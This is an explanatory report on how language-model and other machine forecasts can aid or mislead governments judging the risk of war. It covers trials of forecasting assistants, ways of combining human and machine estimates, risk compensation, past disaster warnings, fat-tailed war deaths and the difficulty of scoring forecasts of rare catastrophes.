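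Machine forecasts were most useful when few people were forecasting. When the researchers removed some of the human forecasts from the combined pool, accuracy fell less if the pool also included machine forecasts. This suggests they could help a foreign ministry that has many countries to watch and few analysts.

### Trials of language model assistants

An assistant that can discuss a question may help ordinary forecasters more than a number on a chart does. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave people a chatbot to use while answering six forecasting questions about the end of the year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Their analysis covers 991 people. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to follow the methods of superforecasters. Another used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The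 control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

People with the good assistant had 24% smaller errors than the control group, and people with the deliberately bad assistant had 28% smaller errors. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on the results. Without it, errors were 41% smaller with the good assistant and 29% smaller with the bad one.

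People who used the bad assistant forecast migrant arrivals slightly better than the control group, even though the assistant's own forecast, when the researchers asked it directly, was almost six times the true number. They evidently didn't just copy its answers, and may have rejected the most implausible ones while still learning something from the conversation.

The trial is encouraging, but none of its questions was about whether a war would begin. It also shows that people forecast better with an assistant than without one, but not that their forecasts are better than the assistant's own. The best systems have likely caught up with superforecasters, so a government also needs to know whether its analysts make the machine's forecasts better or worse.

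### When a combination beats either alone

A person can improve on a more accurate machine if the two make different mistakes, and the same is true of a machine that is less accurate than people. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined forecasts using the formula

combined forecast = outside forecast + λ × (model's forecast − outside forecast)

The outside forecast might come from a market or a crowd, and λ is how far to move from it toward the model's forecast. Suppose a market gives ten events a 70% chance each, and seven happen. A model gives five of them 90%, of which four happen, and gives the other five 30%, of which three happen. The market's Brier score is 0.21 and the model's is 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the market is more accurate. But the model has partly distinguished the more likely events from the less likely ones. Moving 30%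 of the way from the market's forecast to the model's (λ = 0.3) gives forecasts of 76% and 58%, which score 0.201, better than either the market or the model alone.

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar effect on 4,974 questions. Their best model's Brier score was almost 25% worse than the outside forecasts' score, yet combining the two improved on the outside forecasts by 3.35%. The models were fairly weak and couldn't search for news. They improved the outside forecasts most where few people had taken part in the market or crowd. By the same reasoning, an analyst should improve a machine's forecast most when she has information that isn't in the news.

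Another method is to bring in a second person only when the first person and the machine disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, have a person and a machine answer a yes-or-no question independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, the second person breaks the tie. If each person is right with probability p, the machine is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, then

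accuracy = pm + p × [p(1 − m) + m(1 − p)]

When people are right 70% of the time and the machine 75%, this method is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. But if the machine is right 90% of the time, the method is right only 86.8% of the time, so involving people makes the answers less accurate. The method's advantage also shrinks if people and machines tend to make the same mistakes.

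Berger and colleagues tested the method on six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting. The method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the vote of three people and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions. They also cite a meta-analysis that found people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

A yes-or-no vote can hide a serious risk. In the example of the secret report, two analysts estimate a 40% chance of an attack and a machine estimates 10%, so all three would vote that an attack is unlikely. If the government should take precautions when the chance is above 20%, it would do better to ask whether the chance is that high. Both analysts would then vote yes, and the tie-breaker would overrule the machine.

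### The missing studies of real crises

None of these studies observed leaders or command staffs deciding how much to trust a forecast in a real crisis. Most participants were members of the public, and even the cadets and national security professionals completed short surveys. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little evidence on how militaries use AI.

It is hard to predict which mistake would be more common in a crisis. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people followed advice more often in harder rounds, so time pressure and confusion might increase automation bias. But they also cite research suggesting that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise. Brookings' *Uncomfortable ground truths* warns that senior leaders may rely too heavily on predictive systems without understanding their limits. In US intelligence, neglect is the better-documented problem so far.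 Samotin and colleagues describe how the agencies have struggled to make crowdsourced forecasts a regular part of their analysis, though those forecasts came from people rather than machines.

Researchers could learn more from exercises based on disguised past crises. They could give some teams a good forecast, others a misleading one and the rest none. The exercises could also include a secret report that was unavailable to the machine. Comparing the teams' decisions would show how often they followed bad forecasts and how often they ignored good ones. The exercises would still differ from real crises because players would know that no lives depended on their choices.

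### Recording one's own estimate first

If an analyst writes down her probability before seeing the machine's, the machine's forecast can't influence her first judgment, and her agency can score both forecasts later. Writing it down first would be most useful if she also recorded the evidence behind her estimate, so that colleagues could check whether the machine had the same information.

The experiments provide little direct evidence that writing down an estimate before seeing the advice helps people trust it the right amount. Participants in the aircraft and advice studies all answered first, so there was no comparison group that saw the advice before answering. Some participants still switched to wrong answers, and the professionals still ignored most of the advice. Writing down an estimate might also make people more attached to it.

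Better evidence supports combining independent estimates. When Tiwari and colleagues showed their language models an outside forecast before the models answered, the benefit of combining the models' answers with that forecast fell by about half. The experiment tested language models, not people, but an analyst who starts from a machine's forecast may likewise contribute less of her own information.

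An agency could use a formula to combine the analyst's estimate with the machine's, so that the analyst doesn't have to decide how much to defer to the machine. However, a formula fitted to ordinary questions might give too little weight to a decisive secret report, so the analyst should be able to override it if she states her reasons.

### Showing the track record and the spread of estimates

People respond to what they are told about an adviser's quality. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. But the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, so the descriptions gave the cadets no information about its accuracy. A real track record should be more useful if it covers similar questions. A model's success at forecasting whether wars will continue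 is weak evidence that it can forecast new ones.

Logg and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even though it was more accurate than they were. They were more forgiving of their own errors. An analyst also needs a record of her own accuracy to compare with the machine's. But Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, report that many people in the US intelligence agencies resist scientific measurement of their forecasts and prefer that reviewers critique the analysis.

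Separate estimates from several models may reveal disagreement that an average would hide. If four models give 10% and one gives 50%, the analyst should find out whether the fifth had information that the others lacked. But similar estimates aren't necessarily accurate, since five models could all give about 10% because none of them had access to a relevant secret report. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, people who could choose among several models rarely did so, and the option didn't reliably improve their accuracy.

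Training has somewhat better support. Some SAGE participants received about 30 minutes of instruction on probability, how the models worked and when to trust them, while others read popular articles about forecasting. The trained group was more accurate by about half a standard deviation. The training covered several subjects, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgment about when to trust the models.

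### Intelligence standards and a responsible person

Stebbins and colleagues want agencies to fit forecasts into the standards and techniques that analysts already use. One such technique is red team analysis, in which staff challenge a judgment by reasoning as an adversary would. Using forecasts this way could make them harder to ignore, and analysts could explain in their reports why they disagreed with the model. But the proposal doesn't include a trial, and many of the existing techniques have had little scientific testing.

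Reports would also have to make clear how the two numbers are related. If a president reads that analysts estimate a 40% chance of attack and the model estimates 10%, he might average them to get 25%. But the analysts' estimate already takes the model's forecast into account, so the average would count the model twice and partly discard the secret report.

The last proposal, which Juliette Kayyem, the former homeland security official, made on the Harvard Kennedy School panel, is to keep a named person responsible for the decision. This ensures that someone has the authority to reject a bad forecast, but none of the experiments tested whether it keeps people from trusting forecasts too much or too little. It could even encourage automation bias, because officials who turn out to be wrong can blame the model only if they followed it. Reviewers could reduce this incentive by judging officials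 on the reasons they recorded at the time, including any information the model did not have, rather than on the outcome alone.

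## Taking more risk, or waiting, because a forecast exists

Having a forecast could lead a leader to make a worse decision, even if the leader knows how far to trust it. In an appendix to their paper on training language models to forecast, Zou and colleagues list several plausible ways this could happen, but they did not test any of them.

### Low risks and false confidence

Zou and colleagues worry that a forecasting system could raise its users' confidence more than their knowledge, as extra variables did for Slovic's handicappers. A minister who gets a new probability every morning may feel well informed about a country even if the forecasts are barely more accurate than the base rate. He might then drop precautions he had kept because he was aware of how little he knew.

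They also expect leaders to misread small probabilities. A leader who hears that an event has a 3% chance may conclude that it won't happen. Official language could encourage this, because the US intelligence scale describes anything from 1% to 5% as "almost no chance." Suppose that a naval patrol through disputed waters has a 3% chance of ending in a clash. One patrol may be worth the risk. But if the minister takes 3% to mean "no" and orders 30 patrols, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one clash is

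1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

Every forecast was accurate, and the government has still made a clash likely.

Zou and colleagues cite research by Kailas Vodrahalli and others on collaboration between people and AI as evidence that people misinterpret probabilities. That research didn't study leaders reading small probabilities of war, so it can't show how often they would make this mistake. Ignoring a 3% risk can also be correct. Under the cost-loss rule, a 3% risk justifies a precaution only if the precaution costs less than 3% of the loss it would avert, so ignoring the risk is a mistake only when such a precaution is available.

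Leaders may also put off a decision until they have a reliable forecast. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) used the name "delay fallacy" for the argument that we should not decide now because we will know more later. We will almost always know more later, so this argument would justify waiting forever.

The temptation to wait is strong because forecasts do improve with time. Zou and colleagues found that, on questions open for at least two months, the accuracy of both the human crowd and their models rose steadily until the answer was known. A leader who waits for the most reliable forecast therefore has the least time left to use it.

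### Where the warning about risk comes from

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues cautioned against over-reliance on forecasts, citing *Risky business* (2000), a lecture on injury prevention by James Hedlund. It reviews the evidence on risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels better protected. For example, people who wear seat belts or hard hats may "use up" some of the extra safety by being less careful.

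Taking more risk because a forecast exists is a different problem from over-reliance. A driver can know exactly how good his brakes are and still choose to drive faster because of them. Zou and colleagues cite the same lecture for the claim that forecasts could lead to riskier actions, and the lecture fits this claim better. The 2021 paper separately cautions about risk-taking, citing an essay by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock on forecasting tournaments. Neither the lecture nor the essay is a study of leaders using forecasts.

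According to Hedlund, people are likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, if it affects how they perform or how safe they feel, if they have a motive to change their behavior, and if they are free to do so. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) explains these four conditions.

### How much people compensate

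The economist Sam Peltzman made the strongest early case in 1975. As Vrolix recounts, he studied US road deaths before and after the government required seat belts and other safety equipment, and concluded that the rules had not reduced the death rate. In his model, drivers trade some safety for speed and thrills, and they drive faster when safety equipment makes speed less dangerous. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further, arguing that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior until they return to it, so safety equipment makes no lasting difference.

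Most later evidence doesn't support the idea that people take enough extra risk to cancel out the whole benefit of a safety measure. After Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, according to one analysis that Vrolix describes, but deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. A study of all 50 US states found a similar pattern in states where police could enforce seat belt laws only after stopping a driver for something else. Drivers may have kept most of the added safety while putting other people in more danger, though the British researchers warned that other factors could have contributed.

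Results outside cars are mixed too. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) gave participants an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap and told them the headgear was only there to hold the tracker. Those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task, although a helmet could not have protected them from anything in it. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the pandemic, people stood closer to someone in a mask, but this offset at most part of the mask's protection.

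Some researchers want to abandon the theory of risk compensation. The injury researcher Barry Pless, quoted by the University of Cambridge, called it "a dead horse that no longer needs to be beaten." Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, argue that fear of risk compensation delays useful protection. According to a King's College London summary, the latest systematic reviews did not justify this fear about HIV prevention drugs or the HPV vaccine. People vaccinated against HPV appeared to have less unprotected sex, judging by their rates of sexually transmitted infection.

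That probably goes too far, since people do seem to compensate for some safety measures. But there is much better evidence that they cancel out part of the benefit than that they cancel out all of it. Some popular examples are also weaker than they look. Smithsonian Magazine's *Buckle Up Your Seatbelt and Behave* points out that the number of Americans killed by floods has hardly changed in a century despite stronger levees, because people moved onto the flood plains. But the US population more than tripled over roughly the same period, so the average person's risk of dying in a flood fell by about two-thirds.

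### From drivers to governments

A leader with a forecast could meet all four of Hedlund's conditions:

| Condition | Driver with better brakes | Leader with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the protection | Feels the difference at once | Sees a probability in each briefing |
| Performs differently or feels safer | Can stop sooner | Expects fewer surprises |
| Has a motive to take more risk | A faster journey | Lower defense spending, or a tougher line in negotiations |
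| Is free to change | Police enforce few traffic laws strictly | Wide freedom in a crisis, unless a legislature or allies must agree |

Vrolix reports stronger evidence that drivers take more risks when they have equipment that prevents accidents, such as antilock brakes, than when they have equipment that reduces injuries, such as airbags. This is possibly because drivers feel the brakes working every day. Leaders get very little such feedback from forecasts of war, so they may change their behavior less than drivers do, or they may judge their safety by the system's reputation.

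Unlike a seat belt, a forecast protects nobody until someone acts on it. Taking more risk after a reassuring forecast is sometimes correct. If the chance of attack really has fallen from 10% to 2%, sending reservists home may be the right use of the forecast. Vrolix describes a model by the traffic psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg in which danger grows when people's feeling of safety rises by more than their actual safety. By this standard, a leader's mistake would be to treat the remaining 2% chance as zero.

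Leaders wouldn't need to become reckless to cancel the benefit of a modest improvement. Suppose that early warnings reduce the average damage from a crisis by 20%. The total damage is back where it started if leaders get into

1 / (1 − 0.20) = 1.25

times as many equally serious crises, an increase of 25%. They may also have less reason for restraint than drivers, who can die in their own crashes. Soldiers and civilians, including those of other countries, bear most of the danger when a leader takes a risk.

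Medicine offers a closer parallel than seat belts. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* discusses systems that look for signs of illness in people's internet searches. Users might avoid the doctor because they assume the system would have alerted them, even if they have never searched for their symptoms. A foreign ministry could likewise assume that a peaceful country is safe because a conflict model hasn't flagged it, although such models are least reliable for peaceful countries. Both effects are conjectures, and evidence about drivers can't settle them. Researchers would have to compare the risks that officials take with and without a forecast.

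### The Red River flood of 1997

Official forecasts of natural disasters provide better evidence of how governments and the public behave. In February 1997, after a winter of heavy snow, the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River would crest at up to 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. That was close to the level of the 1979 flood, which the city had withstood. Grand Forks raised its defenses to roughly 52 feet, about three feet above the forecast. In April the river overtopped them, cresting at more than 54 feet. Most of the city's roughly 50,000 residents had to leave, and the flood caused billions of dollars in damage.

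The forecast was wrong by about five feet, which was not extraordinary for a flood forecast made two months ahead. The larger problem was that forecasters didn't clearly say how wrong it might be. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who studied the flood, found that people interpreted the forecast of 49 feet differently, and that some took it as the most the river could reach. If the errors of such forecasts follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of five feet, a river has about a 27% chance of exceeding its forecast crest by more than three feet. A city council that was told of a one-in-four chance of water over the levees might have built them higher or moved people and property earlier.

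The Weather Service raised its forecast for Grand Forks in the last days before the flood, but when its best forecast came, there was little time left to add to the levees.

It is harder to say that the forecast itself did harm. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues point out that, on one view of harm, showing this requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the forecast. Without one, the city might have prepared for a repeat of 1979 and built no higher. The forecast may have been better than none and still have made people too confident.

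### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes alarmed people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. On March 31, scientists and officials from a national commission on major risks met there. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that there was no danger and that the tremors were favorable because they were releasing energy. Seismologists don't accept this reasoning. Early on April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

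Many local families traditionally went outside after a strong tremor. Relatives of some victims testified that their families had stayed indoors that night because of the official reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. Higher courts later acquitted the scientists but upheld De Bernardinis's conviction with a shorter sentence.

A major earthquake was unlikely on any given night, even during the tremors. If one such series in a hundred ended in disaster within days, the 1% risk wouldn't justify evacuating a city for months, but it could easily justify spending a cold night in the car after a strong tremor. Officials who wanted to prevent panic replaced "unlikely" with "no danger," which removed the reason for even this small precaution. L'Aquila is a clear example of people treating a low risk as no risk, though an official made that change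 before the public heard the forecast. The effect on individual decisions is less certain, because the evidence depends on grieving relatives' memories and some of the victims might have stayed indoors anyway.

Neither forecast came from machine learning, and both concerned nature rather than an adversary. Both are well known because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often forecasts mislead people. But in both cases the experts' uncertainty didn't reach the people who had to act, and a more accurate model wouldn't prevent that. Even when a conflict model produces a full range of possible death tolls, a briefing that gives only the average can mislead a minister. Governments should therefore check what their leaders read as well as what the model produced.

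### When waiting is right

Waiting for a better forecast makes sense when the forecast could change the decision and its benefit outweighs the harm from the delay.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a protective action costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. A leader thinks that the chance of attack is 20%. Acting now costs 10, while doing nothing would cost 20 on average, so acting is better. But a much better forecast is due in a month. There is a one-in-four chance that it will put the probability of attack at 68% and a three-in-four chance that it will be 4%. The leader would act only on the higher figure, so the average cost of waiting for the forecast is

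0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0.04 × 100 = 5.5

The forecast is worth 10 − 5.5 = 4.5, and the leader should wait if the loss from delay is less than that. The table shows how different kinds of delay affect the result.

| What happens during the month | Average cost of waiting | Better choice (acting now costs 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5.5 | Wait |
| The action becomes twice as expensive | 8 | Wait |
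| The action becomes four times as expensive | 13 | Act now |
| The action becomes half as effective | 14 | Act now |
| There is an additional 10% chance of attack before the forecast arrives | 15 | Act now |

Suppose instead that the new forecast could only be 15% or 25%. The leader would know more in a month but would act either way, so the forecast is worth nothing to the decision. Waiting for it would be a loss and a clear example of the delay fallacy.

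Zou and colleagues argue that preventing a risk early is often cheaper than waiting. That seems right for civil wars, because the cost of intervening rose far more steeply in the simulation by Mueller and colleagues than in any row of the table. A government that waited for a confident forecast before spending anything on prevention would usually act too late.

The case for waiting is stronger when the action itself is dangerous. Mobilizing an army may frighten an adversary into attacking, and a government can't undo that by sending the troops home. This danger could justify waiting a few days even if the forecast improves only slightly in that time. Meanwhile, the government can take small, reversible steps, such as canceling leave or moving fuel.

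Machine forecasters could make unnecessary delay less or more common. Consulting an AI agent is quick and hardly slows a decision. But an agent can produce a new forecast every hour, so officials always have a reason to wait for the next one. To guard against this, a government could decide in advance what probability would make it act, and estimate the last date on which action would still work. If that date arrives before a better forecast does, it should decide using the forecast it has.

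## Rare catastrophes and the size of the loss

A government that sets in advance the probability of war at which it would act also needs to know how much it could lose, because the cost-loss rule compares the probability with C / L, the cost of acting divided by the possible loss. A probabilistic forecast doesn't provide L. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme events, and Philip Tetlock wrote about this gap in the essay that Hendrycks and colleagues cited when they cautioned about risk-taking.

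### Probability and exposure

Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish yes-or-no predictions from exposure, which is how much someone gains or loses and can take many values. Suppose a forecaster in a tournament gives a 10% chance that two countries will be at war by December. If 30 soldiers die in a border clash that counts as a war under the tournament's rules, the forecaster's Brier score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The score would be the same if the two countries destroyed each other's capitals with nuclear weapons.

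Real wars differ almost as much. Ethiopia's government fought one rebel group for 25 years with about 650 deaths, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in four years. A yes-or-no question about civil war would resolve to "yes" in both cases. Taleb and Tetlock, in a passage reposted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, write that a few people foresaw a war among Europe's great powers in the early 20th century, but almost nobody expected it to kill twenty million.

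The most likely outcome can therefore be a poor guide to action. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably rise, although he has bet that it will fall. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1 and a 30% chance of falling by 10, the average change is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3

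so the bet makes sense. In the same way, a leader can correctly believe that peace is likely and still have good reason to spend heavily on defense.

### How one war can dominate the average

War deaths have a fat-tailed distribution, which means that extreme values are much more common than in a bell-shaped one. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. A single war can therefore greatly change the average death toll. By contrast, one more person barely changes the average height of a crowd, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

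Suppose that 94 wars killed 7,900 people each and one killed 16.6 million. The average would be about 183,000 deaths per war, and the largest war would account for 96% of all the deaths. A researcher whose records ended just before that war would put the average at 7,900.

The sizes of the larger wars fit a simple formula, which *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) estimates from the 51 wars between 1823 and 2003 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The share of these wars that reach x deaths is roughly

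(7,061 / x)^0.53

| Battle deaths | Share of the larger wars that reach this size | Expected number out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 83% | 42 |
| 100,000 | 25% | 13 |
| 1 million | 7% | 4 |
| 10 million | 2% | 1 |

When the exponent in this formula is below 1, the average is infinite. In practice, the average in the records keeps jumping upward as larger wars occur. Since no war can kill more people than exist, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) recalculates the average with the world's population as the limit. Using 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, it estimates that the true average is at least 1.5 times the average in the records.

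Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* objects to the assumption that a single stable process produced all these wars, from Roman infantry formations to nuclear attacks. That is a good reason to distrust the exact multiplier. But the main point doesn't depend on earlier wars, because wars since 1823 alone have a fat tail.

Fat tails also mean that multiplying the probability of exceeding a threshold by the threshold itself can greatly underestimate the expected loss. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and a planner multiplies it by 1,000. If attacks follow a formula like the one above with an exponent of 1.5, a thinner tail than that of wars, those above the threshold kill 3,000 people on average. The planner has therefore underestimated the expected deaths from these attacks by two-thirds. Raising the threshold to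 a million doesn't help, because attacks above it would kill three million on average.

Correctly predicting that a war will start removes only a small part of the uncertainty about the loss, because the size of a war remains uncertain even after it begins. Clauset and colleagues studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that deaths sometimes rose 10- or 100-fold from one year to the next. Such jumps were about as likely as equally large falls. The largest civil wars tended to become less deadly, but wars between states had a persistent risk of further escalation. The evidence on wars between states is thinner because only 18 of them lasted long enough to show a change from year to year.

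### Why nobody can check very small probabilities

Suppose that the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% in each of many independent cases. The chance of seeing none in n cases is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5%, the usual threshold for a surprising result, when

n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

About 300 cases have to pass without a catastrophe before there is good evidence that the chance of one is below 1% per case. If the chance were exactly 1%, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no catastrophe in the first 100 cases. Good evidence that the chance is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without a catastrophe.

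At one case a year, collecting 300 cases would take three centuries. Researchers can count each country separately to get more cases per year, but those cases aren't independent, because one world war would involve dozens of countries. Claims that the world has become safer have the same problem. Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have been 93 years apart on average. If they happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of having none in sixty years is about 50%, so sixty years without one is little evidence that the danger has fallen.

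Brier scores barely reflect such differences. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and one of 0.1% scores 0.000001, so they differ by about 0.0001. The gap in scores between superforecasters and ordinary people on ForecastBench is about 400 times larger. Until the first catastrophe, the person who says 0.1% has a slightly better score, even if the true chance is 1%.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, suggest using a logarithmic score for rare catastrophes because it heavily penalizes forecasters who give a tiny probability to something that happens. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the catastrophe happens, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1%, 6.9 for 0.1% and infinite for 0%. This discourages people from rounding a risk down to zero. But the lower forecast scores better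 whenever no catastrophe happens, so the scores can't be used to identify the better forecaster in time to prevent the first catastrophe.

The tournaments that made superforecasters famous mostly left out very unlikely events. Tetlock and colleagues explain that question writers chose events they thought had a 10–90% chance of happening. Asking whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day was too easy, because nearly everyone would get it right. The superforecasters' record is therefore very weak evidence of their skill at judging risks of 1% or less.

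In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with how likely people thought the long-run catastrophes were. This doesn't prove that accurate forecasters are bad at judging catastrophes, since nobody knows the right answers. But a leader who asked the most accurate forecasters to settle a dispute about catastrophic risk would find that they disagree too.

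### The case for reducing exposure

Taleb concludes that tournaments can't establish that anyone is able to forecast catastrophes. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) argues that governments managing pandemics should study the whole range of possible losses, especially the extremes, rather than rely on champion forecasters. On this view, a government gains more from reducing its exposure than from refining its probability estimates. It could store food, keep a backup line to the adversary's leaders, or spread out its forces so that one strike can't destroy them.

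Exposure is also easier to check than probability. An inspector can count the grain in a warehouse today, but nobody can tell whether the chance of nuclear war this year is 1% or 0.1%. Halving the damage halves the expected loss, whichever probability is right.

But whether the measure is worth its cost depends on the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose it costs 1 and would reduce the loss in a catastrophe from 1,000 to 500. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the measure saves 5 on average, which is more than it costs, but if the chance is 0.1%, it saves only 0.5 and isn't worth taking.

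### Whether forecasts and preparation are complements

Tetlock and colleagues base their reply on this dependence. Taleb and his coauthors accept that some claims of catastrophic risk are frivolous, and a government needs a way to dismiss those. Otherwise anyone with a frightening story could block a technology, such as genetically modified crops or a particle collider. Deciding which stories are too far-fetched requires a judgment of probability, even if nobody writes it down.

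They therefore see forecasting and preparation as complements. Forecasters try to separate real dangers from false ones, and leaders decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid missing a real danger. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical figures based roughly on tournament results:

| Share of real events that forecasters catch | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
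|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

In these figures, superforecasters cut false alarms by almost half for a leader who is content to catch half of the events, but they make little difference to one who wants to catch 99%. This weakens the argument, because catastrophes are the events leaders most need to catch. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, though they say nobody knows how quickly.

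In their response, Taleb and colleagues deny that the two approaches are complements. They ask what practical difference it would make to raise the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Under the cost-loss rule, that increase matters only for an action that costs between 15% and 17% of the loss it would avert, so they are right about most decisions. But Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a president who, in the fall of 2019, raises the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, which would justify spending up to ten times as much on precautions.

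A more serious objection is that the probability of an event and the expected loss can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a region has a 10% chance of a war that would kill 10,000 people, which makes 1,000 expected deaths. Then the great powers sign defense pacts with the countries there. War becomes half as likely, but there is now a 0.1% chance of one that kills 10 million, along with a 4.9% chance of the smaller war. Expected deaths are

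0.049 × 10,000 + 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,490

A perfect forecaster of "war by December" would report that the risk had halved, while expected deaths had risen tenfold.

This is a strong argument against relying on a single yes-or-no question, but not against forecasting. A government could ask separately for the chances of more than 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths. Tetlock and colleagues agree that estimating the danger of a huge war requires a full range of outcomes, and the second VIEWS contest asked for one. Zou and colleagues also assembled numerical questions to test whether language models can give calibrated ranges for quantities that vary enormously, such as the number of people who will catch a disease. These methods distinguish a border clash from a nuclear exchange. However, the estimated chance of the largest loss still can't be checked, so a government shouldn't cancel preparations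 it can afford just because that estimate is low.

### Chains of conditional questions

One partial solution is to break a rare catastrophe into steps, some of which are common enough to check. Suppose that there is a 20% chance of a crisis between two nuclear powers, a 25% chance that a crisis leads to fighting, and a 20% chance that fighting leads to a nuclear attack. The chance of a nuclear attack by this route is

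0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 1%

Many crises occur around the world, so forecasters can build a record on the first step and perhaps the second. But nuclear powers have seldom fought each other, so the last step remains a guess. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if all three are 1.5 times too high, the result is about 3.4 times too high. The chain omits other routes, such as an accidental launch without a crisis.

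Chains may be more useful for finding early indicators. Suppose a government puts the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 2%. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the adversary will cut the emergency telephone line between the two capitals this year. If that happens, the government would raise its forecast to 6%, and otherwise it would lower it to 1%. Learning whether the line will be cut would remove little of the uncertainty about war, even though a cut would triple the estimated risk. It would reduce the expected Brier score of the ten-year forecast from 0.0196 to 0.0192, or by about 2%. A cut might still justify a cheap precaution.

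The most thorough test of this method concerns a different catastrophe, human extinction caused by AI before 2100. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each to name events that had a reasonable chance of happening and would greatly change that person's estimate of the risk. They then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own view of the risk.

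From these estimates, McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from a question's answer. Questions due to be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, though people usually ask the popular questions for their own sake, not as indicators of something else.

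The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. It removed only about 6% of the uncertainty, and such deaths would be a very late warning. The most informative question with an answer due by 2030 removed less than 4%. The eight raters spent no more than a minute on each question. Above all, the study measured what people expected to change their minds, not whether the indicators precede catastrophe. Some of the questions will have answers in 2030, when researchers can at least check whether people update as they said they would.

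People with different views also need different indicators. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared people worried about AI with skeptics and found that the questions most informative to one group were mostly not the most informative to the other. If a government's advisers disagree about an adversary, the government should probably ask each camp which events would change its mind and watch for both sets of events.

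### Systems that raise unasked questions

All of these methods work only if someone has already thought of the danger. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed machine forecasting to refine estimates of well-defined risks, along with an advisory system that they reasoned could uncover new ones. The advisory system would draw on far more history than any adviser remembers and supply relevant base rates. Later versions might identify who has a stake in a decision, propose ways to measure success and explain the trade-offs between options.

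Parts of this proposal now exist. Developers such as Chandak and colleagues have built programs that turn news articles or research papers into precise forecasting questions, but questions made this way mostly concern matters that someone has already noticed. GIDE 3's Matchmaker program covered another part of the proposal by suggesting options. Any official with access to a modern language model can also ask it what is missing from a plan. There seems to be no public evidence on how often the answers include a serious danger that experienced staff had missed.

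Analysts could use conditional questions to look for such dangers. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that people may discover a factor they had missed by seeing which events someone else considers important. Analysts could write a chain of events leading to war, then have a language model write its own and compare the two.

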